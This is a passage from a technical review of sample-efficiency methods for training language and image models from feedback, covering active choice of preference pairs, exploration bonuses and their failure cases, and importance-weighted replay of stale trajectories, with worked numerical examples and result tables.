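Asghari and colleagues tested only one rule for choosing the pair, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine on the same prompts. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote a response, and an ensemble estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. The rule under test then picked two responses, and a language-model judge labelled them. The team used the resulting dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, to train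 a reward model.

For example, suppose the ensemble scores response A at 2.0 ± 0.2, B at −1.0 ± 0.2, C at 0.5 ± 1.0 and D at 0.4 ± 1.0. InfoMax selects the pair with the most uncertain outcome, which is C and D, since either could easily be better. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest gap that the estimates allow. That pair is A and B, which could be as much as 3.4 points apart, even though A is almost certainly better.

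The table gives the improvement over the starting model for seven of the rules. The policy column averages four benchmarks, the reward-model column uses RewardBench 2, and both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Pair it picks | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
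| MaxMin | Best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest possible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be best, one that may be worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's answer over a small one's, with no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Picking the most uncertain pair was worse than picking at random for fine-tuning the policy. It was slightly better for the reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider meaningful. Rules for finding two excellent responses also did badly, because such pairs contain little contrast.

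This seems to contradict Asghari and colleagues, whose best algorithm uses nearly the same rule as InfoMax, but the two projects use labelled pairs differently. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trains the policy directly on them, and DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down however similar they are. Asghari and colleagues use uncertain pairs mainly to train the reward model, whose scores are then used to pick high- and low-scoring responses for the policy to learn from, so nobody has to label those clear contrasts. The results are consistent if uncertainty is a good criterion for choosing a reward model's training pairs and a large gap is a good one for choosing a policy's.

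With the two new gap-seeking rules, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 pairs chosen at random. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset. The method uses thirty responses per label, about the same as the 32 in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, and Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their gains are mainly in labelling.

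DeltaQwen complicates the case for active learning because it produced the best DPO policy in the table without querying an annotator. It pairs answers from a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. Much of its lead came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and it did much worse when the team replaced DPO with either of two similar training methods. It also produced a worse reward model than random pairs did. Still, for ordinary chat tasks, a developer using DPO might do well to try it before paying for labels.

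Asking about closely matched pairs has a stronger theoretical basis than these results suggest. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, treat the task as predicting the winner of every pair correctly. They put a confidence interval around each pair's score gap. The winner is clear only when the interval excludes zero, whatever its width. Standard methods of experimental design select pairs by width alone, so they use labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead request labels for pairs whose intervals include zero, and they report more accurate reward models on real preference datasets.

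Their approach needs many more labels as the gap between two responses narrows. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so settling a gap of 0.1 takes roughly 100 times as many labels as settling a gap of 1. Those extra labels do little to improve the policy, since either response would be about equally good. Close pairs are also the ones on which human labellers disagree, so a rule that favours them would collect more of the pairs that Wang and colleagues had to discard.

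All of these rules depend on a reliable estimate of uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several estimators with active and random queries. Active queries clearly beat random ones with an ensemble and with two other methods that approximate a range of plausible models, but not with dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. The paper's own estimator did about equally well with both kinds of query.

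Active selection may also add little when the starting model is strong. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it in online DPO, using a method that first finds prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then filters response pairs by the gap in their scores. At equal budgets, random selection was hard to beat. Responses from a capable current policy are already varied and relevant, so a random pair may be reasonably useful to label.

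### Questions about things the policy no longer does

An informative label can also be useless because it concerns the wrong outputs. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in simulated robots in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They were following up a puzzling result from earlier work, that selecting queries by ensemble disagreement often did only slightly better than selecting them at random.

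In their simplest test, a point must cross a square to reach a goal. They trained it with PEBBLE, which picks pairs for labelling from its whole replay buffer. Both random selection and selection by disagreement often chose stretches of movement from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. The labels improved the reward model's average accuracy over the whole square, but improved it little where the current policy went.

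Hu and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the queries to the most recent trajectories, typically the last ten, and pick among those at random, using a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They also drew half of each policy-training batch from the same recent trajectories. With the same number of labels, this method did better than PEBBLE and a more elaborate successor on six walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. On the walking and running tasks, they also tried taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the full buffer to find better behaviour, but this made the results worse.

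In the robot experiments, a script with access to the true reward answered all the queries, and a robot's movements are much simpler than text, but the same reasoning applies to language models. Once a language model has stopped writing rambling answers, it gains little from labels that compare two of them, even if the reward model's predictions for them are very uncertain. Hu and colleagues note that methods which query only fresh outputs avoid this problem automatically. The online algorithms of Asghari and colleagues query only fresh outputs, which may explain some of their advantage over labelling the starting policy's responses.

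### Fewer queries for image generators

*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses queries that return a number for one output, such as a laboratory measurement or a rating, instead of a comparison. Its method, SEIKO, follows the loop described earlier. True queries on fresh outputs are used only to refit a learned reward model, and the diffusion model is then trained against the reward model.

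Exploration comes from a bonus added to the learned reward. The bonus is large for outputs unlike those already measured, so the model seeks out both high scores and unfamiliar territory. This is the principle of optimism: when in doubt, assume that an untested option is good, then test it. After each round, the ideal new distribution is

p_new ∝ exp((r̂ + ĝ)/(α + β)) · p_old^(β/(α+β)) · p₀^(α/(α+β))

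Here r̂ is the learned reward, ĝ is the bonus, p_old is the previous version of the model, and p₀ is the original. The constants α and β set the strength of two KL penalties that keep the new model close to p₀ and p_old. Because the formula multiplies by p₀, an output the original model could never produce still has zero probability. This matters when each query is expensive, because a bonus for novelty alone would soon lead the model to produce meaningless images or impossible molecules.

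Uehara and colleagues computed the bonus in two ways. One measures how far an output's features are from those of earlier outputs. The other trains several reward models on random resamples of the data and uses the highest predicted reward.

The first test of SEIKO was on a fluorescent protein, with 2,000 queries in four rounds of 500. The better version of SEIKO reached 3.87, compared with 3.66 for a method that used all its queries on the original model's outputs. For images, the task was to fine-tune Stable Diffusion for aesthetic quality with 15,360 queries, in rounds of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. SEIKO scored 8.17 and the method without adaptive queries scored 7.22. A version that collected data in rounds but had neither the bonus nor the penalty for leaving the previous model scored 6.24, which was worse than not using adaptive queries at all.

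These experiments compare quality at a fixed budget, so they don't show how many queries the method saves. An aesthetic predictor, not people, rated the images. It was trained on more than 400,000 human ratings and provided both the true reward and the final score. A project that already had such a predictor would have little reason to limit its queries.

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects its labels from real people. In each round, Stable Diffusion generates a batch of images for one prompt, and a person marks each image good or bad and picks the best. A small network then learns to place good images near the best one and bad images far from it, and each image's similarity to the best becomes its reward. This reward is continuous, so it can differ between good images, whereas training directly on the marks would give them all the same reward.

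Similar starting noise tends to give similar images, so HERO also saves the noise that produced the good images and starts the next batch from slight variations on it. Half of these variations are based on the noise from the best image. People then see more images that are nearly right and fewer obvious failures.

On the prompt "1 hand", 1,152 labels raised the share of normal-looking hands from 11.9% to 34.2%. D3PO, an earlier method that also collects feedback during training, reached 33.3% with about 5,000 labels. The fourfold saving comes from comparing these two counts. Hiranaka and colleagues took the D3PO result from its original paper, so different people judged each method's hands.

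Four other tasks used 512 marks each. The success rates are averages over three people, each of whom trained a separate model:

| Task | Original model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Narcissus and its reflection in water | 41% | 28% | 91% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41% | 94% | 99.5% |

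For the mountains, rewriting the prompt worked nearly as well and required no feedback. The same people gave the feedback and judged the results, which is reasonable for learning personal taste but makes the figures less objective. The final images started from the saved noise, so the success rates reflect the choice of noise as well as the changes to the model. A developer who ran the tuned model from ordinary noise might see less improvement.

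Both parts of the method helped. On the narcissus task, using the marks directly as rewards of one and zero gave 78% instead of 91%. On the cat task, success rose much more slowly when each batch started from ordinary random noise. Unlike the language-model methods, HERO had people mark every image it generated during training. It saves labels by learning more from each mark and by showing people better images, so the saving doesn't depend on generating extra images. It trains a separate model for each prompt, and how far the results extend to other prompts is another question.

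More recently, *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) has applied the choice of questions to an earlier stage, writing the prompt. It chooses the questions about visual features that should reveal most about what a user wants, and uses the answers to improve the prompt. Given the result for the mountains, this may sometimes be a better use of a person's attention.

### When optimism wastes comparisons

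Uehara and colleagues prove that, on average, their models fall short of any rival by at most twice the average bonus. For simple reward models, this bound falls with the square root of the number of rounds. The proof relies on each query returning a number for one output, so that measuring an unfamiliar output reduces the uncertainty about it. A preference label is less direct because it measures only the difference between two outputs.

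Many methods for language models nevertheless borrow the same idea. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they differ in detail but mostly add an exploration bonus to the training objective. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how this can go wrong, using an example with no prompts and only three possible answers.

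Suppose answer A is worth 1, and answers B and C are worth 0. The method, called VPO, measures uncertainty relative to a fixed reference, which in the simplest case is A. If the first comparison happens to be between B and C, or between two copies of one of them, it gives no information about how either compares with A. Because VPO is optimistic about uncertain answers, it treats both as potentially excellent, and the policy produces them almost exclusively. The next comparison is then also between B and C, which can't resolve the uncertainty about how they compare with A.

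Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best one for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the method allows for and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.05, that is about 243 million comparisons. InstructGPT used a β of 0.01 to 0.02, which would raise the number to more than 10^21 for the same r_max.

The obvious repair, comparing each new answer with one from the starting policy, fails in a different example. Two related methods, XPO and SELM, work roughly this way. Suppose the starting policy nearly always gives a terrible answer, and the task is to learn which of two rare good answers is better. Either good answer beats the terrible one every time, so the labels never separate them. The guaranteed loss is much smaller in this example, and the period of waste grows only in proportion to how rare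 the good answers are, up to a limit.

Li and Yan solve this by comparing an answer from the newest policy with one from the policy just before it, and by measuring uncertainty relative to the current policy instead of a fixed one. The reference then improves along with the policy. Their bound on the total shortfall after T rounds grows as T to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), with no exponential factor. Halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons when β is near zero, and eight times as many when β = 1.

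These examples are worst cases in tiny problems, and no one has shown that a real language model gets stuck like this. A pretrained model rarely starts with three equally likely answers, and people can usually tell good from bad among the answers it gives. But in these examples, as when choosing the most disputed of 16 responses, the program can only pick from what the policy has written. If the policy has almost stopped producing the best kind of answer, the batch will probably not contain one for any selection rule to pick.

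Computing an optimistic policy is also difficult. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the usual bonus is intractable even in fairly small problems. In each round, their algorithm instead picks one reward function at random from those that fit the labels so far, trains a policy to do well on it, and compares a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy. The draws vary widely while the labels leave a lot of doubt about the reward, which makes the policy explore, and they converge as labels accumulate.

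This recovers the square-root rate without the intractable step, but each draw requires another run of reinforcement learning, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore also give a version that updates the policy less often. It collects a batch of trajectory pairs, jointly selects the most informative ones, and sends them out at once so that many people can label them in parallel.

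## How can a trajectory from an old policy train the current one?

Choosing which outputs to label reduces the number of human judgements needed, but it often means generating outputs that nobody labels. Replay reduces the amount of generation by reusing stored trajectories and their old scores. The trainer multiplies each trajectory's contribution to the update by an importance weight, which corrects for the current policy producing that trajectory more or less often than the old one did. This correction is exact on average but extremely noisy for long outputs, so practical methods introduce some systematic error to make updates steadier.

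### Turning one average into another

Let π be the current policy and μ the older policy that produced the stored outputs. For any quantity f that depends on an output y,

E_π[f(y)] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · f(y) = E_μ[w(y) · f(y)]

The middle step only multiplies and divides by μ(y). The ratio w(y) = π(y)/μ(y) is the importance weight. Suppose the old policy gave answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current policy gives each half the time. If A scores 1 and B scores 3, the current policy's average score is 2, but a plain average over the old samples is 1.4. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 = 2, which equals the current policy's average.

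The identity holds only if the old policy could produce everything that the current one can. If the old policy never gave answer B, the buffer contains no samples of B to reweight.

Applied to the policy gradient, the same step gives

∇J = E_μ[w · A · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Calculating w adds little computation. The buffer stores the probability the old policy gave each token when generating it, and the trainer has to compute the current probability anyway.

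A trajectory's weight can be close to 1 even after many updates. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) therefore treat age as an incomplete measure of how outdated a trajectory is. When an update interrupts a long response, they recompute the probabilities of the text written so far and average the absolute change in log-probability per token. If the change is small, they count the age built up during writing less heavily when choosing which trajectories to discard.

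### The clipped objective

Most trainers for language models apply the weight one token at a time and limit its effect. The standard way of doing this comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. For each token, PPO computes the ratio rₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ) and maximises

min(rₜ · A, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

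The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest endpoint. ε is commonly 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token has an advantage A of +1 and had a probability of 0.50 under the old policy. If its probability is now 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the gradient is 1.1 · ∇ log π, which is the weighted policy gradient for that token. If its probability is 0.61, the ratio is 1.22, but the objective stays at 1.2 and the gradient is zero, so the token no longer contributes to the update.

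Taking the minimum makes the clip one-sided. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) points out that the clip acts only on tokens that have already moved in the direction the advantage favours. If the ratio for a token from a good response has fallen to 0.7, the token keeps its gradient, which pushes the ratio back up.

PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO needs no such network because its baseline is the group's average score, and every token in response i has the same advantage Aᵢ. Its objective averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each response, then over the group of G responses:

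J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(rᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ)

Some versions subtract a KL penalty as well.

Even ordinary training with these algorithms uses slightly old data. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) splits each batch of 512 into eight parts and makes one update per part, so the last part trains a policy seven updates newer than the one that generated it. Zheng and colleagues make four updates per batch, and the data they call fresh are zero to three updates old. A trainer can also reuse a batch several times, which is replay on a small scale.

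Replay only requires keeping responses for longer. Sun and colleagues generate part of each batch and fill the rest from a buffer of recent responses, discarding the oldest when it is full. They store a group only if it contains both right and wrong answers, since otherwise every advantage is zero. The importance ratio compares the current policy with the one that generated the response. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a system where slow responses finish under an old policy while training continues, so one batch contains responses from several versions of the policy.

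The stored advantages also go out of date. If the old policy solved a problem in two of eight attempts, each correct answer got an advantage of 0.75. If the current policy solves it in seven of eight, a fresh correct answer would get 0.125. Without clipping, an outdated baseline cancels out on average but makes the updates noisier.

### How small changes multiply

The weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. Suppose each token in a 500-token response is 0.01 nats more likely under the current policy than under the old one. Every token ratio is then e^0.01, or about 1.01, which is far inside PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the weight of the whole response is e^5, or about 148. If each token were 0.01 nats less likely instead, the weight would be about 0.007 and the response would hardly count.

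A policy update raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring trajectory, so when the trainer reuses that trajectory, many of its ratios are likely to be slightly above 1.

The *effective sample size* measures the damage:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 trajectories all have a weight of 1, it is 100. If 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 148, it is 247² / 22,003, or about 2.8. The heavy trajectory supplies 60% of the total weight, and the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over three fresh samples, even though the trainer has computed gradients for 100.

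*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how the noise grows with length. If the token ratios are independent and have variance δ, the weight of a T-token response has variance (1 + δ)^T − 1. With δ = 0.01, a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 0.1, which is still inside the clip range. A batch of 1,000 old responses is then equivalent to about 608 fresh ones if each response has 50 tokens, 137 at 200 tokens, and 7 at 500 tokens. The average weight is always 1, but most weights fall close to zero while a few become very large, as Ma and colleagues describe.

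### Which error to accept

Trainers avoid this problem by using an inexact weight whose error is tolerable. The table compares the main choices for the response whose 500 tokens each gained 0.01 nats of log-probability.

| Weight | Value in the example | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the current token | 1.01 | Ignores how likely the preceding text has become | Low |
| Product over the whole response | 148 | None | Very high for long outputs |
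| Product up to the current token | 1.01, rising to 148 | None, if the advantage doesn't depend on later tokens | Lower than for the whole product, but grows along the response |
| Geometric mean of all the ratios | 1.01 | No longer the exact correction | Low |
| Whole product, truncated at 8 | 8 | Undercounts outputs the current policy strongly favours | Limited by the cap |
| Token ratio, with a limit on the second moment | 1.01 | As for the token ratio, plus the loss of a few extreme tokens | Low, though some large ratios remain |

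PPO and GRPO weight each token's update by the ratio of the current policy's probability for that token to the old policy's. Suppose the old policy began its answers with "No" 10% of the time and the current one does so 50% of the time. The ratio corrects the update for the word "No", but later tokens in those answers still count as if only 10% of answers began that way. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as an unbiased gradient for a different objective.

 

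*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that the gap between that objective and the true expected score is at most A_max · T² · κ, where A_max is the largest advantage, T is the number of tokens, and κ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies at each position, averaged over positions. For 500 tokens, κ must be under 0.0000004 nats to keep the bound below a tenth of A_max. For a given κ, the bound quadruples when the length doubles. This is a worst case, and the real error may be far smaller.

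Zhang and colleagues propose weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to that token. Later tokens can't change how likely the policy was to reach it, so their ratios add noise without correcting anything. They also widen the clip range in proportion to the square root of the token's position, because the product drifts further from 1 as the response goes on. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.8%, against 54.6% with GRPO and 55.5% with GSPO, which uses the geometric mean. With the new weight but a fixed clip range, the model averaged only 55.7%, so most of the advantage over GSPO at this size came from the clipping.

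The proof that this weight is unbiased also doesn't quite cover the algorithm the team used in its experiments. The proof assumes an advantage that depends only on the text so far, but the team gave every token the final result of the whole response. That result depends partly on how the old policy finished the response, and the weight doesn't correct for this.

Clipping discards some of the most useful parts of old data. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as staleness grows, GRPO clips more tokens and training becomes less stable. Zheng and colleagues examined 90 million training tokens and found that the policy tended to be unsure what to write next at tokens with ratios far from 1. Frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which start or connect steps of reasoning.

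Their alternative, M2PO, limits the average of (log rₜ)² across the batch to 0.04, counting only tokens on which PPO's clip could act. It removes the token with the largest value and recomputes the average, repeating until the average is under the limit. Suppose 990 such tokens have a log-ratio of 0.1 and ten have a log-ratio of 2. The average is 0.050, and removing three of the ten brings it down to 0.038. PPO's clip would have stopped the gradient for all ten, while M2PO keeps the other seven, whose ratios of about 7.4 add variance. With a 32-billion-parameter model and data at least 256 updates old, M2PO reduced the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%.

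Simply loosening the clip is riskier. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that with a looser clip, training on stale data made strong progress early on and then collapsed. It traces the collapse to tokens from low-scoring responses, because the policy can keep lowering their probability with each update while the stored data stay the same.

Other recent methods try to narrow the gap between the token ratio and the full product. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) uses a weight based on the preceding text and reports beating M2PO by 1.4 points on average in its more off-policy setting. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) applies a random acceptance test to each token, treats those that pass as if the current policy had generated them, and keeps the token ratio for the rest.

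### Taking smaller steps when few samples count

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, keep the whole-response weight, truncated at 8, and change the size of the update instead. In the example with 99 ordinary trajectories and one heavy one, truncation alone raises the effective sample size from 2.8 to about 70. Truncation was the best of the clipping and masking methods they tried, but it only delayed the collapse of training. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with data up to ten updates old, the effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the old and current policies rose sharply and accuracy dropped.

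Their remedy, VCPO, borrows a rule of thumb about batch sizes. With common optimisers such as Adam, a batch k times larger can support a learning rate √k times higher. If a batch of 100 is really worth three samples, the learning rate should fall accordingly:

learning rate = usual rate × √(ESS share now / ESS share on fresh data)

An effective sample size of 2.8 out of 100 would cut the learning rate to about a sixth of its usual value, if fresh data gave the full 100. VCPO computes the effective sample size from the weights before truncation, so truncation doesn't mask a low value. Even on fresh data, the effective sample size can be well below the number of samples, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. In a task with long responses and tool use, it was only 55% of the number of samples.

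VCPO also changes the baseline to the value that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²

Here Rᵢ is the score of trajectory i and gᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose the gradients are equally large, the trajectory with weight 148 scores 1, and the others average 0.5. The heavy trajectory's weighted advantage is about 73 with the ordinary mean as the baseline, but only about 0.3 with the new baseline, which is almost equal to that trajectory's score. Computing the new baseline requires the size of every trajectory's gradient, which made each training step 19% longer in the team's implementation.

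With both changes, training stayed stable on data up to at least 128 updates old and matched the results of training on fresh data. Using a learning rate ten times lower throughout also reduced the risk of collapse, but it slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy. Adding a small KL penalty to the reward didn't prevent collapse. Acting on effective sample size helped, which is stronger evidence of its link to instability than the order of events alone. But the tests covered only tasks with verifiable rewards and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Effective sample size can also fail to reveal a problem, because it can be high when a batch happens not to include the rare trajectory with a very large weight.

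Huang and colleagues also found that M2PO became unstable with data only 12 updates old, although Zheng and colleagues had used it successfully with data 256 updates old. Differences in setup could explain this. Zheng and colleagues trained on batches in which all the data were about equally old, whereas Huang and colleagues mixed ages and let one response span several policy versions. Variation in the data's age may therefore matter more than the age itself. Huang and colleagues also ran that comparison on graphics cards known to enlarge the mismatch between generation and training.

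Importance weights alone may not be enough to train larger models on old trajectories. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) refreshed the policy that generated responses only once every 64 updates. Two methods that used importance weights lost much of their accuracy at 8 and 32 billion parameters, while one that combined the weights with a KL penalty kept its gains.

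### Replaying the making of an image

Image generators have far fewer steps per trajectory than a long response has tokens, but each step can produce an extreme ratio. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed the running product, adapted replay to flow-matching models in *OP-GRPO*, which builds on Flow-GRPO.

After each round, OP-GRPO considers the highest-scoring trajectory from each prompt's group for the buffer, which holds at most one trajectory per prompt. It compares the new trajectory with the one stored for that prompt, or with the lowest-scoring entry in the buffer if the prompt has none, and keeps whichever scores higher. Stored scores decay over time, so newer trajectories can replace old ones more easily. When the trainer draws a prompt from the buffer, it generates one image fewer than usual and completes the group with the stored trajectory.

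Reusing old trajectories helps most when a task is hard. Suppose all eight images in a group fail and score zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing. If a stored success with a score of 1 replaces one of the failures, its advantage is about +2.6, and each remaining failure has an advantage of about −0.4.

Training on a stored trajectory involves three policies: the one that produced the trajectory (p_off), the one at the start of the current round (p_old), and the one the trainer is updating (p). PPO's clip is meant to limit how far one round of updates moves the policy. Sun and colleagues, who work with text, apply the clip to p/p_off. If p_old/p_off is already 1.5 for some step, p/p_off is outside the clip range before the round begins. With this approach, the clip removed over 40% of the replayed samples.

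OP-GRPO clips only p/p_old, then multiplies the result by a separate weight for the whole trajectory, which is the product of p_old/p_off over its steps. If p is 2% above p_old on that step, the ratio is 1.02, which is too small a change to be clipped, and the factor of 1.5 goes into the weight. The share of clipped samples fell to 11.8%. The idea has precedents in language-model training, and *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) traces it to work by Jacob Hilton and colleagues in 2022.

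The correction leaves some bias, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The weight is meant for a trajectory drawn at random from the old policy, but the stored trajectory is the best of a group, and the formula doesn't correct for that selection.

### Why the last denoising steps cause trouble

For one coordinate z of the image, the Gaussian that a denoising step samples from has mean m and standard deviation s, and its log-density is

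log p(z) = −(z − m)² / (2s²) − log s − ½ log 2π

Suppose the means under p_old and p_off differ by d and s is the same for both. A stored step is z = m_off + s·u, where u is a standard normal random number. Subtracting one log-density from the other cancels the last two terms and leaves

log(p_old/p_off) = u · d/s − d² / (2s²)

Everything depends on d/s. The table shows what happens when the means differ by 0.01 and the noise shrinks:

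| Noise s | Ratio for u between −1 and 1 | Effective share of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 to 1.02 | Almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 96% |
| 0.005 | 0.02 to 1.00 | 2% |

In the last row, about one draw in 740 has a ratio above 54. An image has thousands of coordinates, and their log-ratios add up.

The difference between the means doesn't shrink fast enough to prevent this. In OP-GRPO, d is the step size h times the difference between the two models' predictions, while s is the current noise level times √h. If h and the difference in predictions stay fixed, d/s grows without limit as the noise level approaches zero. In practice, the log-probabilities of replayed samples were steady for most of the trajectory and dropped sharply in the last few steps.

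OP-GRPO therefore uses the stored trajectory only up to a cut-off and lets the current policy generate the remaining steps. These late steps change the picture only slightly. Training became unstable without the cut-off and eventually diverged without the trajectory weight.

### What OP-GRPO saved

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks: placing the right objects in a scene, writing legible text in an image, and scoring well on PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. They report that OP-GRPO needed on average 34.2% of Flow-GRPO's training steps to reach its final performance.

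| Task | Step | Flow-GRPO | OP-GRPO | Flow-GRPO, best | OP-GRPO, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a scene | 1,020 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Text in an image | 720 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PickScore | 720 | 22.19 | 23.27 | 23.32 | 23.64 |

OP-GRPO scored clearly higher than Flow-GRPO at the same step, but the 34.2% figure is hard to reconcile with these scores. Flow-GRPO ran for 1,600 steps, and 34.2% of that is about 550, but OP-GRPO was still below Flow-GRPO's best score on every task after 720 or 1,020 steps. Those best scores may come from longer runs, in which case OP-GRPO needed 34.2% of the steps to match Flow-GRPO's score at step 1,600, not its best score. On a video task, writing legible text with the Wan2.1 model, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final result in 30.1% of the training time.

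The amount of replay needs tuning. Training converged only 23.1% faster with 5% replayed samples. With 25%, it converged faster still but was less stable and at risk of diverging.

Training in fewer steps requires fewer generated images and fewer scores. Little of this reduction comes from reusing images, since each group of eight still needs seven new ones. It comes mainly from the policy learning more from each step. Replay doesn't reduce the number of human labels, because automatic checks or PickScore supplied every reward. The importance weights adjust only for the change in the policy, so they can't correct PickScore's mistakes.

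## How much does replay save, and when does training break down?

In one study of mathematics problems, replay cut the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by up to about 40%. In other experiments, training on responses generated 8 to 32 updates earlier lowered accuracy by several points, and some runs collapsed. The studies differ in how much fresh data went into training, how large the updates were, and whether researchers counted updates or compute. Nearly all used verifiable rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about training on learned preferences.

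### Late responses and repeated responses

Asynchronous training and replay both train on stale data, but only replay reduces how much text the policy generates. In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate responses while others update the policy, so neither group sits idle waiting for the other. The trainer uses each response only once, possibly several updates after it was generated, so the policy generates as much text as before. Replay keeps responses after their first use and trains on them again, so the policy needs to generate fewer.

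Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveyed sixteen open-source libraries for asynchronous training and found a common design, in which a buffer connects separate pools of hardware for generation and training. Adding replay to such a system is a small change, because the trainer only has to leave responses in the buffer after using them. Even so, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy. It points out that generating a response takes only passes through the model, whereas older applications of reinforcement learning required interactions with an environment. Language models that use tools require them too. In a search task that Ma and colleagues describe, a round of 128 prompts, with eight responses each and up to five searches per response, can require over 5,000 searches.

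### How much reuse is worthwhile?

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal et al., 2026) tested a simple buffer. Workers keep adding responses, the oldest ones drop out when the buffer is full, and trainers sample from it at random without removing anything.

Suppose each update comes with R new responses and trains on a batch of B, and the buffer holds N. A response then stays in the buffer for x = N/R updates, and the trainer uses it y = B/R times on average. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, gives the quantity that the best design minimises for a fixed compute budget:

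J(x, y) = σ²(x) · (1 + y/μ) · (1/y + 1/x + ρ)

σ²(x) is the variance of the gradient from a single response, which grows as the buffer keeps older ones. The middle factor is the compute spent per new response, where μ is the cost of generating a response divided by the cost of training on it once. The last factor measures the lack of variety in the data. Larger batches and larger buffers reduce it, but never below ρ, which allows for the fact that stored responses have already influenced the policy now training on them.

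For a given x, the best amount of reuse is

y* = √(μ / (ρ + 1/x))

If generation becomes four times as expensive, the trainer should therefore use each response twice as often.

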